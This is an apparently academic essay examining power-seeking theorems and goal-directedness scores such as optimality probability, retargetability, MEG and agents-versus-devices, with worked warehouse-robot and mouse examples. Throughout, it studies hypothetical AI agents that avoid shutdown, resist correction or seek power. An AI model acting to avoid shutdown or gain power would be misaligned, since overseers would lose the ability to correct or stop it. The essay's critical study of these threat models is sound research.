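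| What goals range over | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Probability that dying is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| final images | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| observation histories | 1 | 192 | 1/193 |
| action-observation histories | 64 | 192 | 1/4 |

In Turner's own version, the episode lasts 50 steps. With four pixels, this changes the middle figure to about 1 in 10³⁰ and leaves the other two unchanged.

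The result in the last row doesn't depend on uniform draws. Equally many histories begin with pixel 1 and with pixel 2, so the swap argument works in both directions and every orbit splits evenly between the two. Turner says that optimal behaviour for such goals looks like random twitching. Ofer's log had the same effect on the robot because it put the actions into the state.

Goals with finer distinctions can either strengthen or weaken the tendency to survive. The tendency becomes enormously stronger when goals cover the earlier images as well as the final one, because only a surviving agent can vary the earlier images. Adding the actions removes the tendency, since a dead agent can still vary its actions. The difference between the last two rows can be slight in practice. If each observation includes a readout of the agent's previous choice, and the readout keeps working after death, an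 observation history already contains the actions.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used goals over actions to make a related point. Take any policy whatsoever, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most any agent can earn, so the policy maximises U. This works for both a robot that plays chess and a robot that twitches. Even if the twitching robot breaks down, there is a utility function that gives the maximum score for breaking down at exactly that moment.

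When an episode can end early, the construction should give no points after the first departure from the policy. Suppose the policy sends Anna's robot down the ramp and the points stop at shutdown. Obeying earns one point. Without the change, a robot that turns right loses that point but can then follow the policy in the corridor and collect a point at each later step, so disobeying once is the better plan.

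Shah was responding to an argument from coherence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Some people inferred that a very intelligent AI, which would presumably avoid inconsistency, must pursue goals in the sense that makes AI dangerous. The usual example of inconsistency is someone who pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea. She ends up with her original drink, threepence poorer, which is a mistake if she cares only about drinks and money. But if she has preferences over whole histories, she may have wanted exactly those trades, and we can't tell from her behaviour that she didn't.

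Restricting goals to states makes the axioms more restrictive, but it also excludes some sensible behaviour. Suppose a security robot could stay in either of two rooms but alternates between them. No reward defined only on the rooms makes alternating the only best policy. If one room has a higher reward, the robot should stay there, and if the rewards are equal, all policies are equally good. To give the robot a goal that favours alternating over staying put, an analyst has to let the goal depend on the robot's previous room or add that room to the state.

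Shah's construction and Turner's result describe the same collection of goals. The four-step webcam example has 256 action sequences, and each is optimal for a random goal over action-observation histories with probability 1/256. Knowing that an agent maximises one of these goals therefore does not help us predict what it will do.

An argument that advanced AI will seek power thus needs some reason to expect it to care about outcomes. Grace (2021) disputes Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence still pushes systems towards pursuing goals. Others reply to Shah that training which grades results will weed out a system that wastes effort going in circles, even if some utility function over histories would reward that behavior. This is a good reason to expect systems to care about outcomes, but it comes from how people train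 them, not from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

Limited storage is another reason to doubt that real goals are arbitrary functions of histories. In the 50-step webcam example, a goal that assigned an unrelated number to every observation history would require storing about 10³⁰ numbers. Any goal that fits inside a machine must have a much shorter description, for example because it depends on only a few features.

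### Features of states

Suppose reward in Anna's model depends only on the colour of the floor. OFF has a grey floor, and the rooms for all three jobs have blue floors. A reward function then assigns one number to grey and one to blue. With independent draws and γ near 1, each colour is equally likely to have the higher number, so the probability that "right" is optimal falls from 3/4 to 1/2. If the packing room had a green floor, the probability would be 2/3.

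Defining rewards over features can also raise the probability that "right" is optimal. If all five of Ben's bays have grey floors and each job has its own colour, the probability rises from 3/8 to 3/4, because states with the same colour share a single draw. Ben's bays also shared a draw when he carried Anna's rewards over to his model.

Turner worked out a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. The original swap argument exchanges OFF with A. If we exchange the states first and then look up the colour, OFF goes to A and then to blue. If we look up the colour first and then exchange grey with blue, OFF goes to grey and then to blue. When both orders give the same colour, the swap argument still works, with numbers assigned to features instead of rewards assigned to states. In the coloured warehouse, the two orders agree for OFF, which is the outcome we need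 to copy. But there is only one colour on the right to copy it to, so the result is a tie.

The condition fails more often when features come in amounts. Suppose that reward is a weighted sum of two features, the number of boxes the robot handles and the distance it drives:

| Outcome | Boxes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| OFF | 0 | 0 |
| sorting | 1 | 0 |
| patrolling | 0 | 1 |
| packing | 1 | 1 |

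If either weight is positive, some job beats OFF. If both are negative, OFF is best because it involves neither handling boxes nor driving. Exchanging the two weights doesn't change whether either is positive, so some orbits unanimously favour shutdown, others unanimously favour work, and no claim holds for most of every orbit. In terms of Turner's condition, exchanging OFF with sorting gives the features (1, 0), while exchanging the two features of OFF leaves (0, 0).

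The range of the weights now also matters. OFF is optimal with probability 1/4 if the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, but with probability 0 if they are uniform between 0 and 1. When each state has its own reward, the same change of range makes no difference, because scaling all the rewards equally, or adding the same amount to each, preserves every comparison.

Turner applies this kind of reasoning to the strategy game StarCraft II, with an agent whose reward depends on the resources it holds at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, a good enough training process teaches the agent to gather that resource. If every weight is negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away, and after that, training gives it no incentive to avoid losing. The conclusion then depends on which weights designers might plausibly choose, which is much easier to judge than how they might assign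 an unrelated number to every state of a game.

### Weighting goals by simplicity

Another way to favour goals that fit inside a machine, suggested by Ofer, is to keep every goal but give less weight to the complicated ones. The standard measure of complexity is description length, K(R), which is the length in bits of the shortest program in a chosen programming language that computes the reward function R. Each R then gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K(R)), so each additional bit halves the weight.

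This largely solves the problem with the bays. If there are a thousand bays, a goal that favours one particular bay has to specify its number, which takes about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It therefore gets roughly a thousandth of the weight of a similar goal that favours being off in any bay. The thousand single-bay goals together weigh about as much as that one goal. Under IID reward, by contrast, a thousand bays raised the probability of shutdown to 99.7%.

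But the same arithmetic weakens the argument that most goals favour survival. Suppose R favours OFF, and there are N ways to stay on. For each of them, we can turn the program for R into a program for a swapped reward function by adding an instruction to exchange OFF with that outcome. The instruction takes a fixed c bits, plus about log₂ N bits to specify the outcome. Each swapped version therefore has at least about 2^(−c)/N times the weight of R, so together the N versions have at least about 2^(−c) times its weight, whatever the value of N. If c is 10, the argument guarantees only that goals favouring survival have at least about a thousandth of the weight of goals favouring shutdown, though they may have far more. Turner has called his own result for simplicity-weighted state rewards "somewhat weak".

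The length of an object's shortest description also depends on the choice of programming language. By the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that the shortest descriptions of any object in the two languages differ in length by at most c bits. This is because anyone can run a program from either language in the other by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the length of the interpreter doesn't depend on the program.

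People sometimes take this theorem to mean that the choice of language hardly matters. For very long objects that is fair, because a thousand bits are negligible next to a billion. Weights depend on differences in length, however, and a fixed difference in bits multiplies a weight by a fixed factor. Suppose the shortest program for "keep working" takes 20 bits in one language and the shortest program for "be off" takes 25. The odds are then 32 to 1 in favour of working. A second language has a built-in command for OFF, which cuts the second program to 15 bits and leaves the first at 20. The odds are now 32 to 1 in favour of shutdown. A change of ten bits has moved the odds by a factor of 1,024, and a real interpreter is much longer than ten bits. (The theorem allows each of the two lengths to change by c, in opposite directions, so it only limits the change in odds to a factor of 2^(2c).)

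Simplicity weights are less troubling when used to predict data, because observations can correct them. Ten observations, each twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under its rival, are enough to overcome prior odds of a thousand to one against the true hypothesis. A claim about what most goals favour, made before anyone has built the system, has no observations to correct it.

Nor do simplicity weights determine what goals range over. "Always flip pixel 2" is a very short description of a goal about actions.

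### Changing a parameter instead of a goal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that an agent maximises anything. It considers any procedure that chooses among outcomes and has an adjustable parameter, which can be a reward function but doesn't have to be.

Take a small set of outcomes and a large one. A procedure is retargetable from the small set to the large one if a single permutation turns every parameter setting that favours the small set into one that favours the large set. For the stronger property of n-fold retargetability, Turner and Tadepalli require n permutations for which three things hold:

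- each permutation turns a setting that favours the small set into one that favours the large set;
- the analyst counts the new settings as allowed;
- all the new settings are different from one another.

Every setting that favours the small set then has n partners of its own that favour the large set, so each orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour the large set as favour the small one. In the fork, the parameter is the list of rewards, and we can exchange OFF with A, B or C, so n = 3. This matches the earlier count of 540 arrangements to 180.

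The theorem covers procedures that do not resemble planning. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. Pac-Man runs into the ghost at setting 1 and survives at the other five, so five times as many settings favour survival. But a designer could just as easily assign five settings to the collision and one to survival, and the theorem would then give a five-to-one ratio in favour of the collision. The theorem applies however the settings are assigned, but it does not explain why a designer would choose a particular assignment.

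The choice of parameter also matters in the paper's main example, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where it reverses the verdict on the same first move. The player starts on a platform and has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose a procedure has a separate reward for each first move and picks the highest. Whenever "down" has the highest reward, swapping that reward with any of the other four makes the procedure choose a different move, so most settings favour a move other than "down". Now suppose that every first move except "down" is fatal, and that the procedure instead has a separate reward for each screen the player could eventually reach. A player who climbs down can reach a huge number of screens, so most settings favour "down".

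Turner and Tadepalli give a practical reason to choose outcomes. Developers want training methods that they can direct at many tasks by changing the reward. A method that can be redirected only from one first move to another would be of little use. Whether a method can be retargeted through reward also depends on how capable it is. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward for items in other rooms can lead it there. Go-Explore, a later method, explores much better, and Turner and Tadepalli think this makes it more retargetable. They speculate that methods will generally become more retargetable as they become more capable.

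I think this improves on an unexplained list of goals, because the parameter is now something people actually adjust. But developers who adjust a reward don't shuffle its values at random, and their habits would affect whether the second condition on the list holds. If a warehouse firm only ever considers reward functions that rank OFF first at the end of a shift, then no permutation in the fork takes an allowed setting to one that favours work, and the theorem does not apply.

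### From counting goals to predicting them

Turner's theorems concern how many goals favour an action, while the worry about AI is what a system will probably do. In his dissertation summary, Turner infers the second from the first, arguing that since most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent would very probably resist correction.

One way to justify this step is the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. A long-standing problem with the principle is that we can list the possibilities in more than one way. If Anna knows nothing about the robot's goal and treats each final state as equally likely to be its favourite, the probability of shutdown is 1/4 on her list and 5/8 on Ben's. If she considers only whether the favourite is OFF or something else, the probability is 1/2.

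Critics of counting arguments can also cite machine learning. Suppose a network learns to answer yes-or-no questions from a training set that leaves out a thousand possible questions. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer the missing questions, and nearly all of them get only about half right. If we treated them all as equally likely, we would expect trained networks to do no better than chance on new questions, yet they often do well. A defender can answer that we should have counted settings of the network's internal parameters, because many settings may implement the same simple rule. That may well be right, but the defender then needs a good reason to count parameter settings rather than sets of answers.

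Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises a similar objection, which he calls designer neutrality. He distinguishes two readings of a claim about most permutations. On the first reading, the claim describes an agent that is unsure of its own reward function. Permuting the rewards afterwards is irrelevant to what this agent does, because it already maximises expected reward given its uncertainty. On the second, the claim means that the designers or the environment could easily have produced one of the permuted reward functions instead. That would be relevant, but Thorstad thinks it needs an argument, because designers exercise judgment.

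His example is an agent that can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. There are 24 ways to assign the true moral values of these four options among them, and 18 put something other than helping on top, but nobody would conclude from this that a fairly decent agent is likely to harm her.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours entering it. Ben's storage room is a small Dreamland. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the agent would value all the states in Dreamland alike, we are reasoning about what agents value rather than counting states. If it would prefer Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep it from doing harm. The first answer seems clearly better to me, and it isn't fatal to the theorems, though anyone who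 uses them has to defend a distribution over goals.

Optimality probability leaves room for that, since an analyst can compute it for a realistic distribution. Suppose the warehouse robot's designers have a probability p of giving it a goal that favours shutdown at the end of a shift, and that otherwise its goal is a random draw from Anna's IID distribution. With γ near 1, "down" is optimal with probability

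p + (1 − p)/4.

If p is 0.9, this is 92.5%. "Right" is then optimal only 7.5% of the time, which few people would call a tendency to avoid shutdown, though it might still matter to the warehouse's owner. If the failures follow Ben's IID distribution, "right" is optimal 3.75% of the time. The choice between their lists of states still changes this figure by a factor of two, but p matters more, and it cannot be derived from a theorem about permutations.

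Failures are also unlikely to be random draws. A designer who gets a goal slightly wrong has probably still written one about boxes and shifts. This could make failures milder, but it could also make them worse, since a robot with the goal of moving as many boxes as possible has a strong reason not to switch off. Turner does offer reasons to expect designers of advanced AI to fail: they can't learn by trial and error from a mistake that kills everyone, and if one laboratory holds back an unsafe system, a competitor may not. These are the kind of arguments Thorstad asks for, and they don't depend on counting reward functions.

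It is also possible to accept random goals and ask how much follows. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, selects an agent's intrinsic desires at random and finds that instrumental rationality then favours a few kinds of choice. As Thorstad summarises them, these are choices that keep options open, preserve the agent's current desires and leave less to chance. The dispatcher who assigned Ben's bays at random provides an instance of the last, because shutdown was then less likely to be optimal than with a single OFF state. (Against one job instead of three, the average of five uniform draws would still win exactly half the time.)

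None of the three is a bias towards taking control of the world. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. The bias towards preserving desires is also open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

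*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds an element of truth in the convergence thesis and concludes that it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This is to be expected, because if one option lets an agent reach every outcome that another does, plus some more, the first option's best outcome is at least as good under every reward function. An agent with absolute power can reach nearly every outcome, including nearly all those open to other agents, so the comparison doesn't require counting or weighting goals. The robot at the junction has no such option, because going right gives up OFF and going down gives up the jobs.

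Even this comparison depends on what the goals are defined over. If they are defined over action-observation histories, reaching the packing room by a longer route is a different outcome from reaching it directly. Two different first moves never lead to the same history, so neither move can lead to every outcome that the other can.

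## Actions and target variables in goal-directedness scores

MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. It depends on the list of actions and the target variable, though it doesn't require a distribution over reward functions.

### Computing the score

For the mouse in the corridor, the decision variable is its move and the target variable is whether it gets the cheese. The analyst also needs a utility function over the target, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

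The next step is to work out how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a mouse could attain, and for each one they take the most random behaviour that attains it. They don't assume a perfect mouse, because a single mistake would then refute the hypothesis. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, for an average utility of 0.6. The most random behaviour with that average succeeds 80% of the time whether the cheese is on the left or the right. A mouse could also average 0.6 by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the right, but that behaviour is less random, and the hypothesis gives no reason for the difference between the sides.

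For a single decision, these "maximum entropy" policies all have the same form:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of that action).

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. A negative β describes a mouse that avoids the cheese. The score is then

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln(probability the model gives to the actual move) − ln(1/number of actions)].

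With several decisions, the terms in brackets add up, so longer episodes allow higher scores.

For the 80% mouse, the best β is ln 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. For a perfect mouse, the average log probability approaches 0 as β goes to infinity, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum with two actions. In general, the maximum for one decision is the logarithm of the number of actions, and a system reaches it by always taking the one best action or always the one worst.

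Undoing the logarithm makes the units clearer. Since e^0.69 is 2, each move of the perfect mouse is twice as likely if it wants cheese as by chance. For the 80% mouse, the factor is about 1.2.

Fitting β also makes the scale of the utilities irrelevant to MEG, because β can absorb any change of scale. If β were instead fixed at 1, the perfect mouse's moves would have an average log probability of −0.13 under utilities of ±1 and −0.018 under utilities of ±2, so doubling the utilities would make the mouse seem more goal-directed.

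An analyst who doesn't know the utility function takes the highest score over all utility functions on the target variable. For a target with two values, only three cases matter: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

### Three ways to go left

Now suppose another analyst lists walking, trotting and hopping left as three separate actions but keeps "right" as a single action. All three gaits take the mouse to the left end, and nothing about the mouse or the cheese has changed.

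A random guess among the four actions now has a log probability of ln(1/4) = −1.39. When the cheese is on the right, the model of a perfect cheese-seeker still predicts the move with certainty. When it is on the left, the model gives each gait a probability of 1/3, because the hypothesis doesn't specify a gait. The average log probability is ½ ln(1/3) + ½ ln 1 = −0.55, so the score is 1.39 − 0.55 = 0.84, whichever gait the mouse uses.

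The perfect mouse's raw score has gone up, but its share of the maximum has fallen from 100% to 60%. The direction of the change therefore depends on whether an analyst reports raw scores or shares of the maximum.

When the target variable is its final position, a mouse that ignores the cheese and tosses a fair coin between left and right scores 0 with two actions but 0.14 with four. Uniform random choice among the four actions would take it left 75% of the time, but it goes left only half the time. The best available hypothesis is that it mildly prefers the right end, with β times the difference in utility equal to ln 3. This gives "right" a probability of 1/2 and each of the three leftward gaits a probability of 1/6, for an average log probability of −1.24. A mouse that did choose uniformly among the four actions would score 0.

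| List of actions | Maximum | Perfect mouse, target: cheese | Coin-tossing mouse, target: final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| three lefts, one right | 1.39 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| three lefts, three rights | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the last row, splitting both actions equally restores the original scores, because a random choice again goes left half the time. The perfect mouse's share of the maximum still falls, to 39%. If the analyst splits "left" into *a* actions and "right" into *b*, the perfect mouse scores ln((*a* + *b*)/√(*ab*)). This score is lowest when *a* = *b*, and it grows without limit if the analyst keeps splitting one action but not the other.

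The model of a cheese-seeker changes too, as the 80% mouse shows. The mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.25, and the best-fitting model now predicts that it will succeed 94% of the time when the cheese is on the left and 66% when it is on the right. The two rates differ because an imperfect cheese-seeker makes its mistakes partly at random, and three of the four actions go left.

The problem comes from using uniform choice as the baseline, since "uniform" means equal probability for each item on a list. The fix for splitting states also works here. The analyst keeps the original baseline, giving each gait probability 1/6 and "right" 1/2, and looks for the policies that stay as close as possible to it instead of the most random ones. The perfect mouse then scores ln(1/3) − ln(1/6) on the left and ln 1 − ln(1/2) on the right. Both equal ln 2, so its score is again 0.69, and the coin-tosser's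 is 0. But the analyst has to choose which list counts as the original, and it is much less obvious what moving "at random" should mean for a robot arm or a body with many muscles.

POWER doesn't have this problem, because Turner and colleagues compute it from how often each policy visits each state. Two actions with identical effects produce the same visits, so adding a duplicate action doesn't change POWER. If the robot at the fork had three interchangeable ways of turning right, POWER after turning right would still be 3/4. Each of the three would also be optimal with probability 3/4, since tied actions all count as optimal.

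However, a score can inherit problems from both sides. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) score a policy by the ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of getting the policy by drawing a random reward function and taking an optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting it by drawing a policy uniformly at random.

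At the fork, with γ near 1, a random policy turns right half the time. In Anna's model, an optimal policy for a random reward function turns right three quarters of the time. The robot's other choices, such as which job to take, cancel because both procedures spread them evenly. A policy that turns right therefore scores (3/4)/(1/2) = 1.5, and one that goes down scores 0.5. In Ben's model, which has five bays, turning right scores 0.75 and going down scores 1.25, so the policy that shuts the robot down is now the more goal-directed one. If we return to Anna's states, add the three interchangeable ways of turning right, and assume that ties break evenly, random policies turn right as often as optimal ones do, so every policy scores exactly 1.

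Xu and Rivera's experiments also show how much the comparison depends on the structure of the environment. They generated MDPs with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell optimal policies from random ones. In environments where the agent could always stay put, the classifier could use features that Turner and colleagues associate with power, such as moving through states with many exits. But when the transition probabilities were random, 10,000 reward functions gave almost 10,000 different optimal policies, and no policy came up more than three times, so one could infer little about a policy from knowing that it was optimal for some reward function.

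A check in a taxi-driving game was inconclusive. The researchers altered trained policies so that they moved in about half of the states where they would have stayed put. They were surprised that their classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than ordinary trained ones.

They also suggest replacing the random policy with a series of baselines, because random choice is so poor a comparison for a highly coherent policy that the ratio becomes hard to estimate. An earlier online proposal, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, subtracts a correction for how easily a uniformly random policy reaches the goal, so that a system gets little credit for reaching a trivial goal. This is sensible, but if the action set listed three ways of going left, a random policy would reach the left end of the corridor more easily, and that goal would count as more trivial.

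### What the supposed goal is about

The perfect mouse scores 0.69 when the target is the cheese, but 0 when the target is the mouse's final position. It ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so assuming it prefers one end predicts its moves no better than chance, and it scores the same as a mouse that moves at random. The score returns to 0.69 if the target includes the positions of both the mouse and the cheese, because a utility function can then reward a match between them. MacDermott and colleagues likewise point out that the target for a system that follows instructions has to include the instruction, even though the system doesn't affect it.

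The level of detail in the target also matters. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses among eight whole trips, one to each of Ben's five bays and one to each of the three jobs. One robot always parks in bay 4 and another always goes to packing. Both are completely consistent, but their scores depend on the target:

| Target variable | Always bay 4 | Always packing |
|---|---|---|
| off or running | 0.47 | 0.98 |
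| off, sorting, packing or patrolling | 0.47 | 2.08 |
| all eight final states | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The entries are calculated as before. A robot whose only goal is to be off has five equally good trips out of eight, so its score is ln 8 − ln 5 = 0.47. If the goal singles out one trip, the score is ln 8 = 2.08. With Anna's four outcomes as the target, the packing robot appears more than four times as goal-directed as the parking robot. If Anna also listed only four trips, both would score ln 4 = 1.39.

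Making the target finer can never lower the score. Any utility function over "off or running" is also a utility function over the eight final states that ignores some differences between them. The analyst takes the best score over all utility functions, and adding more functions cannot lower the best score. If the target is made so fine that it becomes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah could write down a utility function for any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. They avoid the trivial result by letting analysts choose targets that exclude actions, and they mention a penalty on complicated utility functions as an alternative.

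A theorem in their paper shows that the analyst does not always have to find the ultimate goal. Suppose the system's decisions can affect a distant variable only through some intermediate variables, and nothing else links the decisions to the distant variable. The system then scores at least as high with the intermediate variables as the target as it does with the distant one. For example, suppose the robot's choice of job affects the firm's profit only through the robot's final state. For any utility function over profit, we can assign each final state the average utility of the profit that follows from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, so the same models are available to predict the robot's behaviour. An analyst looking for a goal about next year's profit can therefore find evidence of it by using tonight's final state as the target.

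This doesn't help an analyst who chose the mouse's final position as the target variable. The cheese's position affects both the move and the outcome, which creates a second link between them, so the theorem's condition fails. Where the condition does hold, the score can't distinguish a robot that values packing for its own sake from one that values the profit.

MacDermott and colleagues address the problem of choosing targets by interpreting MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. If the evidence is weak, the system may still have a goal that nobody measured. This answer works well for the mouse that scores 0 on final position, because that score doesn't show that the mouse has no goals.

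It is less satisfying for high scores. The coin-tossing mouse's 0.14 is evidence that it doesn't choose uniformly among walking left, trotting left, hopping left and going right. But there was no reason to expect a uniform choice, and ruling one out doesn't support the idea that the mouse wants to be at the right end. The parking robot's 2.08 is also evidence, but perhaps only of a fixed habit. An evaluator who searched enough combinations of actions and targets could find a high score for almost any regular behaviour, so a score is more informative if the evaluator chose the actions and targets in advance.

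Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical, concluding in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score measures the fit between a model and a system, and isn't an objective property of the system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. In general, they see no easy way to distinguish a goal described by n conditions from one described by the same n conditions plus one more.

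Comparing targets gives a partial answer. If the robot parked in a random bay each night, its score would be 0.47 for both "off or running" and the full list of eight states, so the detail about bays would explain nothing. An analyst could report the coarsest target that reaches the highest score. For the robot that always uses bay 4, that target is bay 4, but the robot may park there only because it is the nearest bay. To find out, the analyst would have to block bay 4 and see what the robot does.

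MEG as defined can't be used to answer questions of that kind, because it averages over the situations the system actually encounters. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions differ and lead them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that deliberately changing the situation might separate true goals from those that merely fit the usual circumstances.

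Rajcic and Søgaard also test the measure when there is no cheese, and when a black hole replaces the cheese so that the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 in both cases, provided that the target is only whether the mouse gets the cheese or ends up in the black hole. A target that records the mouse's route would allow a positive score. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a score of 0 without cheese doesn't mean that the mouse has no interest in cheese. In that case 0 is the only possible score, since no behaviour could provide evidence either way.

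Others regard dependence on a hypothesis as a strength. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which analyses human override as a cost to a goal-directed system, argues that such measures make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. That is fair when researchers report the candidate objective and the list of actions with the score. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions prominently.

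### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. Most of the top row is a cliff, and the wind pushes the agent up one extra square with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

Each policy has two scores. The "known" score uses the reward function that defines the task. The "unknown" score is found by searching over utility functions on the grid squares, represented by a small neural network. In each round, the algorithm for the known score compares the average utility of the actual policy with that of the model and adjusts β to close the gap. This requires running other policies in the environment, so the score can't be computed from recordings of the agent's behaviour alone.

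The first experiment took policies that usually choose the optimal action but choose randomly with probability ε:

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, apart from a tiny rise in the known score at the end. More surprisingly, at ε = 0.1, where the agent is nearly optimal for the task, a utility function found by search gives a score more than ten times that of the task's own reward. The kind of mistakes the agent makes probably explains much of this gap. In MEG's model, an imperfect agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more utility, so an agent competent enough to reach the goal should hardly ever step towards the cliff. The agents in this experiment made mistakes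 regardless of how much utility they would lose, so a utility function with a smaller penalty for the cliff would fit them better.

In the second experiment, the agents were optimal but the goal region varied from one to four squares, running along the top row and down the last column:

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
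| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known score falls as the task gets easier, although it rises slightly between three squares and four. They explain that when more policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The unknown score stays high because the optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the reward function it was optimal for.

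This is the granularity problem again, now in data. The agent was built to reach any square in the region, but the highest-scoring hypothesis was a narrower goal. The search can also miss the best hypothesis, so the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound on the score. With one goal square, the average unknown score is below the known score, which couldn't happen if the search always found the best utility function and the network could represent the true reward.

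Low scores can also result from a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that this, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, may explain consistent failure at a task.

### Agents and devices

Predicting behaviour better than chance is weak evidence for a hypothesis about goals. A falling stone is far more predictable than chance, but Newton's laws explain its path better than a desire to reach the ground does. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) therefore compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" maps what it has observed to an action, and an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal. They give each kind a prior probability of 1/2 and use Bayes' rule to update on the observed behaviour.

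The test system is a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis gives equal prior weight to four possible goals, one for each balloon. It allows for mistakes by averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1. A device's action depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its last action, which makes 24 possible contexts. With four actions available in each context, there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices.

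The results below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each kind of explanation gives to the observed path, so lower numbers are better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

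A difference of 6.9, as in the second row, makes the agent explanation about 900 times as probable as the device explanation. The triangle on the roundabout route took 66 steps when it needed only 36, but the method still classifies it as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. The method gives a randomly moving triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device. It also classifies a circling triangle as a device, and separates the two only by how well the device explanation fits their moves.

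The prior over goals can change whether a system is classified as an agent or a device. On one path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another before arriving. The device explanation scores 64.5 and an agent with a single fixed goal scores 92.1, where lower is better, so the triangle is overwhelmingly likely to be a device. When Orseau and colleagues allow agents to change goals occasionally, with a probability that shrinks over time, the agent explanation scores 30.3 on the same path, and the triangle is overwhelmingly likely to be an agent.

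The circling triangle counts as a device partly because none of the four goals is about going in circles. The general framework allows goals that depend on the whole history, so we could add a fifth goal for which each step of the circle is the only best action. If all T actions are uniquely best, averaging over error rates gives the path a probability of 1/(T + 1), which is 1/26 for 25 steps. The fifth goal has a prior weight of 1/5, so the agent explanation scores at most ln 130 = 4.9, compared with 18.0 for the device. The odds are then about half a million to one that the triangle is an agent. They would be even only if the circling goal had a prior weight of about one in 2.5 million.

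A prior over goals is a finer-grained version of MEG's choice of target variable. Leaving a variable out of the target is like giving zero weight to all the goals that depend on it. A prior can instead give those goals a small weight, which allows for strange goals without making every system look like an agent, but someone has to set the weights.

Orseau and colleagues consider weighting goals and devices by the length of their shortest descriptions. They observe that a device's program could then include an interpreter for agents, so describing any agent as a device would add at most a fixed amount to the description's length. A prior that also penalises long computations weakens this result, but it penalises a device for every calculation and doesn't penalise an agent for planning, so everything may look like an agent. One correction they suggest is to weight a goal of ℓ bits by 2^(−2ℓ)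 instead of 2^(−ℓ), which reduces the weight of a 20-bit goal by a factor of about a million.

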